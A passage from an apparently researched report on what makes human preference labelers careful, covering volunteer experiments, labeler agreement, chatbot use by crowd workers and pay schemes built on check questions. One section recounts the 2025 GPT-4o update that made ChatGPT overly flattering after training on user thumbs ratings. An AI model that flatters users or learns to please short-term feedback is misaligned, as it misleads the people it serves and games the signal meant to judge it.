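A similar message had a larger effect on discussion. In *Think Different*, Ludford, Cosley and colleagues (2004) put 230 MovieLens members into eight discussion groups for five weeks. Members of four groups received a weekly email listing films that fit the week's topic and that they, but few others in their group, had rated. These groups averaged 49 posts a week, while the groups that received only the topic averaged 21. But the list also gave people something to write about, so we can't attribute the whole difference to feeling unique. The statistical test also treated each group's five weeks as independent, although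 a lively discussion in one week can carry over into the next.

These experiments drew on Karau and Williams's account of social loafing, but not all of the results fitted it. The theory predicts that people work harder when they like their group and when they believe their effort makes a difference to it. Ludford and colleagues therefore expected groups whose members had similar tastes to post more, but groups with dissimilar tastes did. In later experiments, Ling and colleagues told MovieLens members how their ratings benefited themselves or others. The theory predicted that these messages would increase contributions, but they reduced them.

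Rashid, Ling and colleagues (2006) suspected that members had resented an obvious attempt to persuade them, so in *Motivating Participation by Displaying the Value of Contribution* they put the same kind of information into the site itself. The site showed each of 160 members 150 films they had probably seen, with up to three smiley faces beside each film. The smileys showed four groups how much a rating would help a particular set of people, while the control group's smileys showed only how likely the member was to have seen the film.

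| Who the smileys said would benefit | Estimated chance of rating a film |
|---|---|
| Fans of genres the member liked | 15.8% |
| All MovieLens users | 10.2% |
| Nobody (control group) | 7.4% |
| The member | 7.2% |
| Fans of genres the member did not like | 5.9% |

Members rated more to help people like themselves than to improve their own recommendations. Rashid and colleagues suggest that experienced members may have noticed that their recommendations had stopped improving, and so doubted that more ratings would help them. They also point out that members may have had fewer opinions about films in genres they disliked, which could explain the lowest figure. A developer might still get more ratings from chatbot users by telling them which users would benefit, such as others learning the same language with the chatbot, than by promising a better product.

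### Telling volunteers that someone checks the work

In a MovieLens experiment described by Cosley, researchers asked 204 members to enter details of new films into the database, and measured both the number and the quality of their contributions. A fellow member checked some members' entries, a film expert checked others', and nobody checked the rest. The researchers told half of each group who, if anyone, would check their entries.

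Cosley and colleagues expected checks to reassure contributors that their work would not be "drowned in a sea of bad information". Their hypothesis is close to the question about labelers because it concerns whether people contribute more when they can trust the rest of the data.

Members could also ignore the films they were supposed to enter and add ones they cared about, which the researchers called hijacking. The table gives the number of contributions per member who signed up and the share of contributions that were hijackings, both calculated from the published totals.

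| Who checked the entries | Did members know? | Contributions per member | Hijackings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Yes | 2.0 | 67% |
| Nobody | No | 2.7 | 24% |
| Another member | Yes | 3.4 | 8% |
| Another member | No | 1.8 | 3% |
| An expert | Yes | 4.4 | 8% |
| An expert | No | 2.6 | 8% |

Members who knew about the checks contributed the most, and it made little difference whether a fellow member or an expert did the checking. Members who knew there were no checks hijacked the most, but only 10 of them contributed anything, so one or two people could account for much of the hijacking.

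These results fit the idea of reassurance, but members who knew about the checks may simply have hijacked less because they knew someone would look at their own entries. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by telling volunteers that someone checks everybody else's work but not theirs. Hijacking was also less common under checks that members didn't know about, so beliefs can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps some members noticed that their films didn't appear on the site straight away.

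Final entries were significantly worse without checks, as expected when nobody corrects mistakes. The quality of members' first attempts also differed between the groups, but not statistically significantly, because individuals varied so much. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that checks affect how much volunteers do, and whether they serve themselves, than that checks make them more careful.

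### Fewer images and more accurate answers

Volunteers on the website Zooniverse help scientists classify images. Much like preference labelers, they don't see one another's answers and rarely interact. Lyons and Zhang (2019), in *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort*, invited 3,300 of them to help classify 1,061 photographs of grazing land in Kenya. Each photograph came with six questions, such as whether it showed trees or green grass.

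A third of the volunteers received a plain invitation. Another third also read that their work would help advance crowd science and machine-learning algorithms. The rest read that it would replace paid student assistants and save the researchers time. In all, 197 people took part, with similar numbers from each group.

Volunteers who read an extra message, either about algorithms or about replacing assistants, classified fewer photographs than those who received only the plain invitation. The plain-invitation group classified more than twice as many as the group that read about replacing assistants. But they answered every question about a photograph correctly only 35 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for the group that read about algorithms and 45 percent for the group that read about assistants. Only the improvement with the message about algorithms was statistically significant.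 The groups spent about the same total time, so volunteers who read an extra message seem to have spent longer on each photograph.

Whether more labels at lower accuracy are better depends on what the data is for. Suppose one volunteer classifies 20 photographs and gets 35 percent completely right, while another classifies 10 and gets 45 percent completely right. The first supplies 7 correct classifications and 13 with at least one mistake, and the second supplies 4.5 and 5.5. A developer who weights every label equally may prefer the second volunteer, especially if volunteers make mistakes because they take the same shortcut.

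The messages may have attracted more careful people rather than making the same people more careful. Lyons and Zhang could not separate these explanations, though their survey suggests that the mix of volunteers changed. Those who came through the plain invitation reported spending the most time on Zooniverse. In *Research as Leisure*, an earlier version of the work, they also ran a survey experiment in which people who decided against volunteering after reading about the task tended to donate money instead.

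None of the messages mentioned how hard other volunteers worked, so the experiment doesn't test conditional cooperation. It does show that a count of contributions can be misleading, since both messages would have looked like failures by the measure used in the MovieLens newsletter experiment.

### A peer who doesn't exist

In the Brooklyn Atlantis project, volunteers tag objects in photographs taken by a robot on the polluted Gowanus Canal in New York. For *Increasing citizen science contribution using a virtual peer*, Laut, Cappa and colleagues (2017) added a bar at the top of the screen that showed a tag count made up by software, presented as the number of tags another participant had given the same image.

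Laut and colleagues split the 120 volunteers into six groups, according to New York University's account, *Virtual peer pressure in citizen science* (2016). One group saw no peer, and two saw a peer whose performance didn't depend on theirs. In the other three, the software tracked how many tags each volunteer gave and kept the peer ahead, behind or level, depending on the group. Volunteers whose peer stayed ahead tagged the most, and Laut and colleagues report a fourfold increase in contributions. Those whose peer stayed behind tagged less than any other group, including the one that saw no peer.

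Horton and Zeckhauser's paid workers showed little sign of doing less after seeing poor work, but the experiment lacked a comparison group that hadn't seen a peer's work. The Brooklyn result suggests that a lazy peer can discourage volunteers, but the size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only about 20 people.

The fourfold increase is easier to understand as a feedback loop. Suppose a volunteer always moves halfway toward the peer's tag count on the screen, and the software keeps that count 20 percent above the volunteer's own. The volunteer then adds 10 percent more tags with each image, reaching about four times the starting number after 15 images. If the software keeps the peer's count 20 percent below instead, the volunteer ends up adding about a fifth as many tags as at the start.

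A true average can't be higher than the group's actual average. Suppose three members rate 10, 20 and 90 films a month, and each moves halfway toward the number they see. If they see the mean, 40, they will rate 25, 30 and 65, and the total stays the same. If they see the median, 20, they will rate 15, 20 and 55, and the total falls by a quarter. Showing everyone a true figure raises the total only if the people below it respond more strongly than the people above it, as they seem to have done on MovieLens.

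An invented peer is therefore the more powerful tool, and in *A model for citizen scientist contribution in an image tagging task* (2016), Laut and colleagues propose using one to "modulate the performance of contributors". But it works by deceiving volunteers, who give up their free time partly because they believe somebody else is giving more, and who might choose differently if they knew this person didn't exist. Lyons and Zhang also kept volunteers unaware that they were in an experiment, with permission from an ethics board, but they didn't invent a colleague. Inventing a peer is easier to defend in a short experiment that tells people the truth afterwards than as a permanent feature of a site.

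The deception could also harm the project, because volunteers who discovered it would have good reason to doubt every other figure they saw, including accurate ones about how carefully people work. A developer needs labelers' trust to correct their beliefs about one another.

A developer can honestly show people a high figure by showing the true median only to those below it, since Chen and colleagues' results suggest that these are the people it motivates. The developer can also show the work of a real, unusually active contributor. In a public radio fundraising campaign that Chen and colleagues cite, donors responded most to gifts between the 90th and 95th percentiles, though they didn't know how unusual those gifts were. Telling people how unusual the contributor is would remove the remaining deception, but it might make the example less persuasive.

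## What preference datasets and labeling platforms show about care

The experiments with volunteers show how people responded when researchers changed what they read. Preference datasets and labeling platforms record people doing the job itself, or one close to it. These records show how often labelers agree, whether their work deteriorates over months, and how often they hand it to a chatbot, but nobody varied what the labelers believed about one another.

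### How often labelers agree

Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labelers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If two labelers each pick the left answer half the time and agree on 75 pairs in 100, kappa is 0.5. The figures below use a weighted version for ratings on a scale, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

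Labelers' agreement about chatbot answers is fairly low in uncleaned data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four labelers. On 39 percent of the pairs, labelers disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them felt strongly. The same was true of 24 percent of the pairs in HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset with three to five labelers per pair.

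Published agreement figures are often much higher because they describe the data after cleaning. According to *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for labelers' helpfulness scores rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after at least two people had reviewed every annotation. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.890 for a newer dataset of 40,476 pairs. Three to five people judged each pair. The researchers kept the three judgments that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart.

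| Dataset | What the figure covers | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Preferences of individual labelers | 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2 | Preferences inferred from all labelers' helpfulness scores | 0.39 |
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness scores before review | 0.47 |
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness scores after review | 0.71 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | The three most similar preferences for each pair | 0.89 |

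Keeping the most similar judgments would produce high agreement even from careless labelers. If five people each choose between two answers by flipping a coin, at least three must choose the same one, so the three most similar judgments always agree perfectly. The effect is weaker in HelpSteer3-Preference, where labelers chose among six levels of preference, and Wang and colleagues also credit strict recruitment and quality control for the agreement. But we can't tell from the figure of 0.89 how careful the labelers were before the filtering.

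Labelers may also pick up habits from the company that manages them. Wang and colleagues noticed that labelers at Scale AI tended to call one answer clearly better, while those at another vendor, Translated, more often called it slightly better. They suggest that Scale AI may have trained its labelers, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments. The two vendors also handled different prompts, which could instead explain the difference.

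Older datasets are a poor guide to present practice. OpenAI's InstructGPT and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, both from 2022, were early examples of training on preference comparisons. Wang and colleagues rate the quality of HH-RLHF as poor because its crowd workers had limited supervision and compared answers from a few weak models. Two weak answers can be hard to choose between, so some of the disagreement in early data may not have come from carelessness. *TaP* (2025), which describes a way to generate preference data automatically, reports that people agreed on nearly 80 percent of 300 sampled items and gives a range of 60 to 75 percent for comparison. Language models agreed with one another more than 90 percent of the time, but models can agree because they share biases.

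### What a noise rate of 20 percent can mean

Liu, Wang and colleagues write that researchers have observed noise rates above 20 percent in many preference datasets. Suppose we count a label as noise if it goes against the majority. At least two very different workforces could then produce a rate of 20 percent:

- Every labeler reads every pair, and sincere opinion splits 80 to 20.
- Careful readers would all agree, but labelers guess on 40 percent of the pairs and get half of those wrong.

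More careful labeling would remove all the noise from the second dataset but none from the first. Careful labelers split 73 to 27 on the sleep advice from the start of the report, so that item alone would have a noise rate of 27 percent.

Zhang and colleagues read samples of the divided pairs to find the causes of disagreement. They judged that length played a part in 38 percent of the MultiPref disagreements and 44 percent of those in HelpSteer2, while errors in the answers played a part in only 14 and 24 percent. Other common causes were formatting and ambiguous prompts. They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste, not from labelers' mistakes.

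This evidence makes it unlikely that most disagreement comes from labelers failing to spot errors, but it does less to rule out carelessness. Someone who reads the two answers afterwards can see that one is longer, but can't tell whether the labelers read both.

### What repeated items add

A developer can learn more by giving a labeler the same pair twice. Liu and colleagues write the probability that the two choices match as

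$$P(\text{same choice}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

As before, η is the share of items the labeler actually examines. δ is the probability that a labeler who examines a pair chooses at random the second time, perhaps because the answers are so close. If δ is zero, careful labelers with settled but different tastes always repeat their own choices, while labelers who guess on 40 percent of the pairs repeat theirs only 80 percent of the time. Repeated items can therefore distinguish the two workforces that had the same noise rate.

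Measuring care from repeated judgments is harder when preferences are weak. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared chatbot answers and judged some of the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. If people always repeat their choice on pairs they examine and guess at random on the rest, they could have examined only 36 percent of the pairs. But a labeler who reads everything and has a weak preference, choosing one answer 80 percent of the time, would also repeat their choice 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

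When labelers had called an answer only slightly better, they chose it again 59 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the other comparisons. We would expect this gap if their preferences were weak, though people who guess may also tend to choose "slightly better". There were so few comparisons that the difference could easily be due to chance.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) comes closer to showing that annotators can hold steady views that differ from one another's. Its annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, and agreed only moderately with one another. When they re-rated pairs after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. Random clicking would have produced larger differences fairly often. However, similarity judgments may be steadier than preferences.

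Some annotators rate even trivial items inconsistently. Ghafouri and colleagues describe one who saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a short greeting on three occasions, and rated it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. They argue that inattention can't fully explain such cases, because inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with the wording and type of content. But an annotator can pass an attention check and still put little thought into rating a greeting.

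Repeating items also fails to detect shortcuts that labelers share. A labeler who always picks the longer answer will pick it again three days later, even if the developer swaps the answers' positions. By this measure, that labeler looks more reliable than a careful one who finds the choice difficult.

### Nine million annotations over several months

If labelers discover that nobody notices careless work, the quality of their work should fall as they gain experience. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, looked for such a decline in about nine million annotations of images by Mechanical Turk workers. Some workers described parts of images, some wrote questions and answers about images, and some checked whether those questions and answers were right.

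The table shows the average accuracy of workers who completed at least 100 tasks, which took them five hours or more.

| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Accuracy here means that a majority of other workers accepted the annotation, so it could have stayed high even if everyone's standards had slipped together. Hata and colleagues tested for this by checking 1,000 items themselves, and they agreed with the majority on 98.2 percent. They also had new workers rejudge 15,000 items six months later, and 99.3 percent of the verdicts were the same. Researchers and labelers rarely agree that closely about which chatbot answer is better.

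Individual workers' accuracy was stable too. A worker's average accuracy on their first five tasks predicted their accuracy on the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4 percentage points. Workers who checked questions and answers became about 25 percent faster without becoming less accurate, so a labeler who speeds up isn't necessarily taking less care.

One kind of shortcut did not lower measured accuracy. A few workers started out describing what was particular to each image but later submitted stock phrases that fitted almost any image. Other workers accepted these phrases because they were true. Hata and colleagues estimate that about 7 percent of the workers describing images and about 2 percent of those writing questions did this. Preference labelers can take such shortcuts even more easily, because either choice is usually acceptable.

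Hata and colleagues tested whether workers were doing only enough to get paid by having 1,134 of them judge whether descriptions matched images. Some had to get 70 percent of the hidden test questions right to have their work accepted, and others 96 percent. Half of each group could see their current score and the score they needed.

Workers in all four groups averaged between 93 and 95 percent, with no significant differences. Those who knew they needed only 70 percent could have guessed on more than half of the items and still scored about 70, but they averaged 94 percent. The threshold mainly affected who stayed. Of the 267 workers who could see that they needed 96 percent, 200 stopped once their score fell below it.

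### Whether steady work counts against a decline

These results may differ from those of the public goods games, in which contributions fell round after round, because the workers earned a fee for each task and couldn't see how carefully anyone else worked. In Neugebauer and colleagues' experiment, contributions also declined little when players couldn't see what others gave. We would therefore expect steady accuracy if workers ignored one another, but also if they were conditional cooperators whose beliefs about one another never changed.

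The results are stronger evidence against the idea that workers learn from their own pay to take less care. Workers in the group with the visible 70 percent threshold had ample opportunity to learn this but did not. They may have had other reasons to be careful, though. Hata and colleagues note that Mechanical Turk workers try to protect their acceptance rate, which affects what other work they can get. Each judgment also took only about four seconds, so guessing saved very little time. Reading two long chatbot answers can take several minutes, which makes skipping them more tempting.

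The figures also reflect the workers who stayed. Only about a quarter of the workers who described images completed 100 tasks, but they produced nearly 95 percent of the descriptions. A project's average care can fall even if no labeler becomes less careful. Suppose half the labelers examine 90 percent of their pairs and the other half examine 50 percent, for an average of 70 percent. If half of the more careful group leaves for better work, the average drops to 63 percent. A developer who saw only the average might conclude that labelers were becoming discouraged.

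### How much work people give to a chatbot

Labelers can now avoid reading by asking a language model for an answer. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) measured this on Prolific in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly with records of 712,930 submissions they had made to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026.

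ChatGPT had contributed to only 1 percent of the submissions, and the share did not rise over time. But 68 percent of the workers had used it at least once. Of the assisted submissions, 64 percent came from 21 people. These counts include studies that allowed AI and exclude other chatbots.

Sehgal and colleagues asked a separate group of Prolific workers whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study, and only 11 percent said yes. About 63 percent of the people surveyed used ChatGPT weekly. If 68 percent of those had used it on a study, the true figure would be at least 43 percent. Fear of admitting it may not be the main reason for the gap, because the estimate was still only 14 percent when another group answered through a method that hid each person's reply. People may forget, or may not count asking ChatGPT a single question as help. The 68 percent could also be too high. Workers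 in this sample averaged about 1,750 submissions each, so even rare mistakes by the software that classified the submissions could make many people look like users.

About half of the AI-assisted submissions involved a choice, a rating or other short fixed answer, which Prolific's AI detector doesn't screen. More than half contained AI material for a personal or subjective response, such as a preference. Researchers paid for 99.6 percent of the assisted submissions, about the same share as for the rest. They also paid for all 60 that Sehgal and colleagues could confirm had broken an explicit ban on AI.

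AI use varies greatly between platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025. They judged from keystrokes, pasted text and other signs that 8 percent of the Prolific participants had used a language model for at least one written answer, compared with 84 percent on Mechanical Turk. Each group had only about 50 people, but the gap is far too large to be chance. When Xu and Malkin asked another 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, none appeared to, though a fall from four people to none could easily be chance. Many of the experiments on paid workers described earlier used Mechanical Turk before chatbots existed, and might give different results there now.

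In a survey reported in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers reported seeing responses written by a language model. Most of those 44 had judged by writing style, which is unreliable and gives no evidence when a worker only clicks on the better answer.

Some employers give people an AI's answer and ask them to correct it. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that they believed an AI had extracted from company reports. They accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply the right figure for each one they rejected. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were skeptical of AI caught more errors.

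### What contractors report about their work and one another

Contractors who train commercial models have told journalists about similar behavior. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents and interviews with several contractors. Some projects for OpenAI had more than ten thousand contractors, all banned from using AI for the work. One contractor said they saw colleagues using it "all the time", and that people regularly lost their jobs for it. Mercor, which employed two of the people Cox interviewed, said it removes anyone it confirms has used AI.

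This is some of the best available evidence of what labelers believe about their colleagues, and it suggests that at least some think cheating is common. But the work they see may be unrepresentative. According to Cox, contractors post suspicious examples in Slack channels and ask whether they are AI-generated, and the answer is usually yes. Nobody asks about ordinary, careful work. If contractors resemble the Prolific workers, most labelers may have used AI at some point while still doing nearly all of the work themselves. A labeler who heard only that most colleagues had used AI might badly overestimate how much of the data was affected.

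Cox also interviewed a contractor who had worked on models for various AI companies and admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. The contractor felt guilty about the work at first, and doubted that the sabotage made much difference because "hundreds of other people" were rating too.

That remark resembles social loafing more than conditional cooperation, since the contractor pointed to the number of other labelers and didn't complain that they were careless. The belief may have made the sabotage easier to live with by making the harm seem small, but it would also give someone who mainly wanted to damage the model less reason to bother. We can't tell whether the contractor held this belief before the sabotage or adopted it afterwards as an excuse, and one anonymous account can't show how common either is.

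Other accounts suggest reasons for low effort that have little to do with colleagues. A contractor who said they had lost their job for using AI told Cox that they took no joy in the work and didn't feel they were contributing to society. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on American data workers, lists low pay, unpaid training, time pressure and unclear standards among their complaints. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reports on underpaid workers in Kenya and the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for them.

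*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows Katya (a pseudonym), who worked for Mercor. She joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were writing prompts, model answers and grading criteria. Managers never told her whose AI she was training or what it was for. She enjoyed the work, but the project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it was canceled. Someone in her position has little reason to think of careful work as an investment in a shared product, even if the other people in the channel are honest.

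### Volunteers and users who supplied the data

OpenAssistant, released in April 2023, is a preference dataset that volunteers built for anyone to use. The volunteers resembled players in a public goods game more than contractors do, since they gave their time to something that would benefit everyone. Wang and colleagues rate the dataset's quality as poor, partly because quality controls were limited. They give the same rating to HH-RLHF, which used crowd workers, so we can't conclude that volunteers are less careful than paid labelers. The volunteers also covered many languages, while the other general-purpose datasets that Wang and colleagues compare with their own were almost all in English.

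OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made ChatGPT overly flattering, shows that user feedback can cause problems even if nobody is careless or dishonest. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on sycophancy* that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. It thought these changes might have caused the problem in combination. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes OpenAI's further assessment that together they had weakened the main reward signal.

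A user who gives a thumbs-up to a flattering answer may have read it closely and sincerely liked it. If many users do this, collecting more ratings only strengthens the push toward flattery, as it does with a shared shortcut. OpenAI's earlier post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. OpenAI also used thumbs ratings when it tested new models on small groups of users, so a model that had learned to please people in the moment could do well on that test too.

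Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that users were influenced by beliefs about other users, so correcting such beliefs wouldn't have solved this problem. More careful reading wouldn't have solved it either if users sincerely enjoyed the flattery.

### Why records need measured beliefs

Like the Mechanical Turk workers, labelers on a preference project could stay careful because they hold themselves to a personal standard or because their beliefs about their colleagues never changed. Agreement rates, answers to repeated items and accuracy scores would look the same in both cases.

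Even a sudden change might not settle the question. Suppose the company dismisses 50 people for using chatbots, and the remaining labelers become more careful. They may now trust their colleagues to work honestly, or they may fear losing their own jobs. If they instead become less careful, they may have concluded that cheating was widespread, or they may resent how the company treated their colleagues.

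Outside researchers can rarely examine even the basic records. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis that found developers of major models almost stopped reporting labelers' backgrounds and training after 2022. A developer could still ask its own labelers what they think of their colleagues' work. Beck and colleagues surveyed people's attitudes to AI a week before inviting them to a seemingly unrelated task, so the work couldn't have shaped the answers. A developer could use the same approach to learn whether labelers who expect carelessness from others later work carelessly themselves. To learn whether the expectation causes the carelessness, the developer would also have to give randomly chosen labelers accurate information about how carefully the others work.

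## Checks and payments that alter the incentive to take care

A developer can choose what to pay labelers for, though it can't easily control what they believe about one another. If pay depends on checks of a labeler's own work, careful labelers earn more even when their colleagues are careless, whereas paying for agreement with colleagues makes a labeler's incentive to take care depend heavily on what they expect of those colleagues.

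### Questions with a known answer

The simplest check is a gold question, an item with a known answer that the developer places among ordinary items. Few preference comparisons have a known answer, so the developer has to find pairs that nearly do. Liu, Cai and colleagues require that almost all careful readers choose the same answer, because an unexpected choice on a pair that divides careful readers may only reflect unusual taste. They also require that the pair look like the rest of the work, since labelers may otherwise save their effort for pairs that stand out.

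Liu, Cai and colleagues use an existing reward model to find candidate check pairs, keeping those on which its prediction is most certain. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the recorded label on more than 90 percent of the tenth of pairs where it was most certain. Experts can then discard any doubtful pairs. But if the reward model overrates long answers, some of its predictions will be certain for the wrong reason, and a labeler who picks by length will pass those checks. That labeler would fail on pairs in which the shorter answer is clearly better.

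In a test on Prolific, 90 people judged which answer was safer in each of nine pairs, two of which were gold questions. They earned a bonus worth half their base payment if they got both gold questions right. Half of the participants saw gold pairs that looked like the others, while the rest saw gold prompts that included an instruction to select a particular answer. The table shows accuracy on the other seven pairs.

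| Type of gold question | Participants who got both right | Participants who got one or both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Looked like the other pairs | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Included an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that the disguised questions identify careful annotators better. The gap is 11 points for those questions and 7 for the others. But one question out of seven is worth 14 points, and each group had 45 people, so the difference between the gaps could easily be due to chance. Every participant faced some kind of check, so the experiment doesn't show that checks made anybody more careful.

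Two gold questions are too few to judge one person. Suppose 95% of careful readers would choose the official answer to each gold question. The next table compares a labeler who examines every pair with one who examines half and guesses on the rest.

| Pass mark | Examines every pair | Examines half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 out of 2 | 90% pass | 53% pass |
| 10 out of 10 | 60% pass | 4% pass |
| 8 out of 10 | 99% pass | 45% pass |
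| 26 out of 30 | 98% pass | 6% pass |

Liu, Cai and colleagues advise using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions. They also warn that annotators can game a small set.

### Feedback while people work

Developers usually keep gold questions secret. With visible gold, they instead tell labelers right after they answer a gold question that it was a test, and show them their mistakes. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, tried this with Mechanical Turk workers who drew boxes around the faces in 140 photographs, each with 1 to 14 faces. They scored the work by how closely the boxes overlapped the correct ones, with 100 as a perfect match.

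| What workers received | Average score |
|---|---|
| No feedback | 73.7 |
| Feedback on a few images at the start | 75.5 |
| Feedback on one image in five | 75.5 |
| Frequent feedback at first, then less | 75.7 |
| The same, plus a running score, bonuses and blocking | 79.3 |

Work got worse over time when workers received no feedback or received it only at the start, but regular feedback kept it steady. Promising a bonus for accurate work had about the same effect as warning workers that poor results would exclude them from future tasks. In another version, workers received a small base payment, and most of their money came afterwards as a bonus for each correct box. Their average score was only 59.5, perhaps because they didn't trust the employer to pay.

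Some of the gain from visible gold checks may come from a change in which workers stayed. Many left after a few images when they encountered the checks, and the most successful version blocked anyone who failed three tests in a row and had a low average score.

In *Influence of deliverable evaluation feedback and additional reward on worker's motivation*, Hijikata (2025) found less benefit from feedback alone. On the Japanese platform CrowdWorks, 645 workers tried to tell two similar flowers apart in two rounds of questions. Seeing their score after the first round encouraged good workers to continue but made neither good nor weak workers more accurate. Offering a bonus for a good score greatly improved weak workers' accuracy in the second round. But it also made workers less likely to continue, especially the weak ones, so those who stayed may have been those who expected to do better.

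Feedback is riskier for preference comparisons than for tasks like finding faces in photographs, where workers can see what they missed. A labeler who learns that the developer preferred the longer of two sleep plans learns only about the developer's taste. Such feedback might lead labelers to agree with one another more often without reading any more carefully.

### Giving a labeler the same pair twice

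A labeler's two choices on a repeated pair match with probability (1 + (1 − δ)η)/2, where η is again the share of pairs the labeler examines and δ the chance of a random second choice on those pairs. If an expert judges the pair instead, Liu, Wang and colleagues show that the labeler and the expert agree with probability

$$\frac{1+\bar{c}\,\eta}{2}, \quad \text{where } c = 4\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

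Here p and p_e are the probabilities that a careful labeler and the expert prefer the first answer, and c̄ is the average of c over all the pairs. If each prefers the first answer with probability 0.8, c is 0.36. The corresponding number for repeated pairs with δ = 0.1 is 0.9, so each repeated pair gives much more evidence about whether the labeler took care.

The table shows roughly how many checks a developer needs to tell two labelers apart if it accepts a one-in-twenty chance of misjudging either. The figures follow from the two formulas.

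| Labelers to tell apart | Repeated pairs | Pairs an expert checks |
|---|---|---|
| One examines 95 percent, the other 50 percent | 40 | 380 |
| One examines 95 percent, the other 80 percent | 220 | 3,300 |

Liu, Wang and colleagues also calculate how many expert checks a developer would need in the best case, where it knows exactly how opinion divides on every pair. The developer would still need 100 to 500 checks per labeler on three of the four datasets they examined. They point out that a company with enough experts to check several hundred pairs per labeler each week could have the experts do the labeling, though it would then need a way to check the experts.

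Repeated pairs lose this advantage if careful labelers choose inconsistently. When each of them picks the plan 80 percent of the time, they repeat their choices only 68 percent of the time, and repeated pairs are no more informative than expert checks.

### Threshold bonuses and linear pay

A developer can turn these checks into pay in two simple ways. A threshold bonus pays a fixed amount B if at least k of n checks succeed. Linear pay rises with the share of checks that succeed. With repeated pairs, its expected value is

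$$\text{base} + \beta \cdot \frac{1+(1-\delta)\eta}{2}$$

where β is the most a labeler can earn from the checks. The table compares the two with 40 repeated pairs, δ at 0.1 and a pass mark of 34 matches.

| Share of pairs examined | Chance of the threshold bonus | Expected share of β under linear pay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 73% |
| 60% | 15% | 77% |
| 70% | 37% | 82% |
| 80% | 68% | 86% |
| 90% | 92% | 91% |
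| 100% | over 99% | 95% |

Suppose B and β are both 10 dollars, and examining another tenth of the batch takes 90 cents' worth of time. With the threshold bonus, a labeler does best by examining a little over 90 percent of the batch, which leaves them about 1.20 dollars better off than guessing throughout. With linear pay, examining another tenth adds only 45 cents to the labeler's pay, so they do best by guessing and collecting half of the 10 dollars. To make examining the batch worthwhile, the developer would have to raise β above 20 dollars, and could lower the base payment to compensate.

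Neither calculation involves any other labeler, so a labeler earns just as much from careful reading whether they believe their colleagues are all careful or all clicking at random. Pay of this kind can't prevent a labeler from resenting careless colleagues, but a labeler who responds by being careless too will earn less.

The threshold bonus looks better in this example, but it exposes labelers to more risk. Someone who works just above the pass mark will sometimes fail through bad luck, and the developer may have to pay extra to attract people who dislike that risk. Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore compare how much each scheme costs a developer relative to observing care directly. As the number of checks n grows, the loss shrinks in proportion to

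$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{I\,n\log n}} \ \text{(threshold bonus)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{I\,n} \ \text{(linear pay)}$$

where I measures how much each check reveals about care. Going from 100 to 400 checks reduces the loss under linear pay to about a quarter, and under a threshold bonus to about 44 percent. No payment scheme can improve on the rate for linear pay. But these results describe what happens as checks become numerous, and don't show which scheme is better with 40 of them. If labelers don't mind risk, linear pay can match direct observation with any number of checks.

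Liu, Cai and colleagues think thresholds give a developer clearer control over how much care labelers choose. They also expect labelers to work closer to the pass mark when there are more checks, because they need less of a safety margin. But in Hata and colleagues' experiment, Mechanical Turk workers who knew they needed only 70 percent averaged 94 percent.

When either scheme relies on repeated pairs, a labeler who always picks the longer answer spends almost no time and earns slightly more than a careful one, because their choices match every time instead of 95 percent of the time. A developer who pays for consistency therefore also needs gold questions where the longer answer is worse.

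### Pay that depends on another labeler

Agreement pay avoids the need for known answers or repeated pairs. Two labelers judge the same pair, and both earn a bonus if they choose the same answer. Suppose each is right 80 percent of the time on pairs they examine, and guesses on the rest. If they examine shares η₁ and η₂ of their pairs, the probability that they match is

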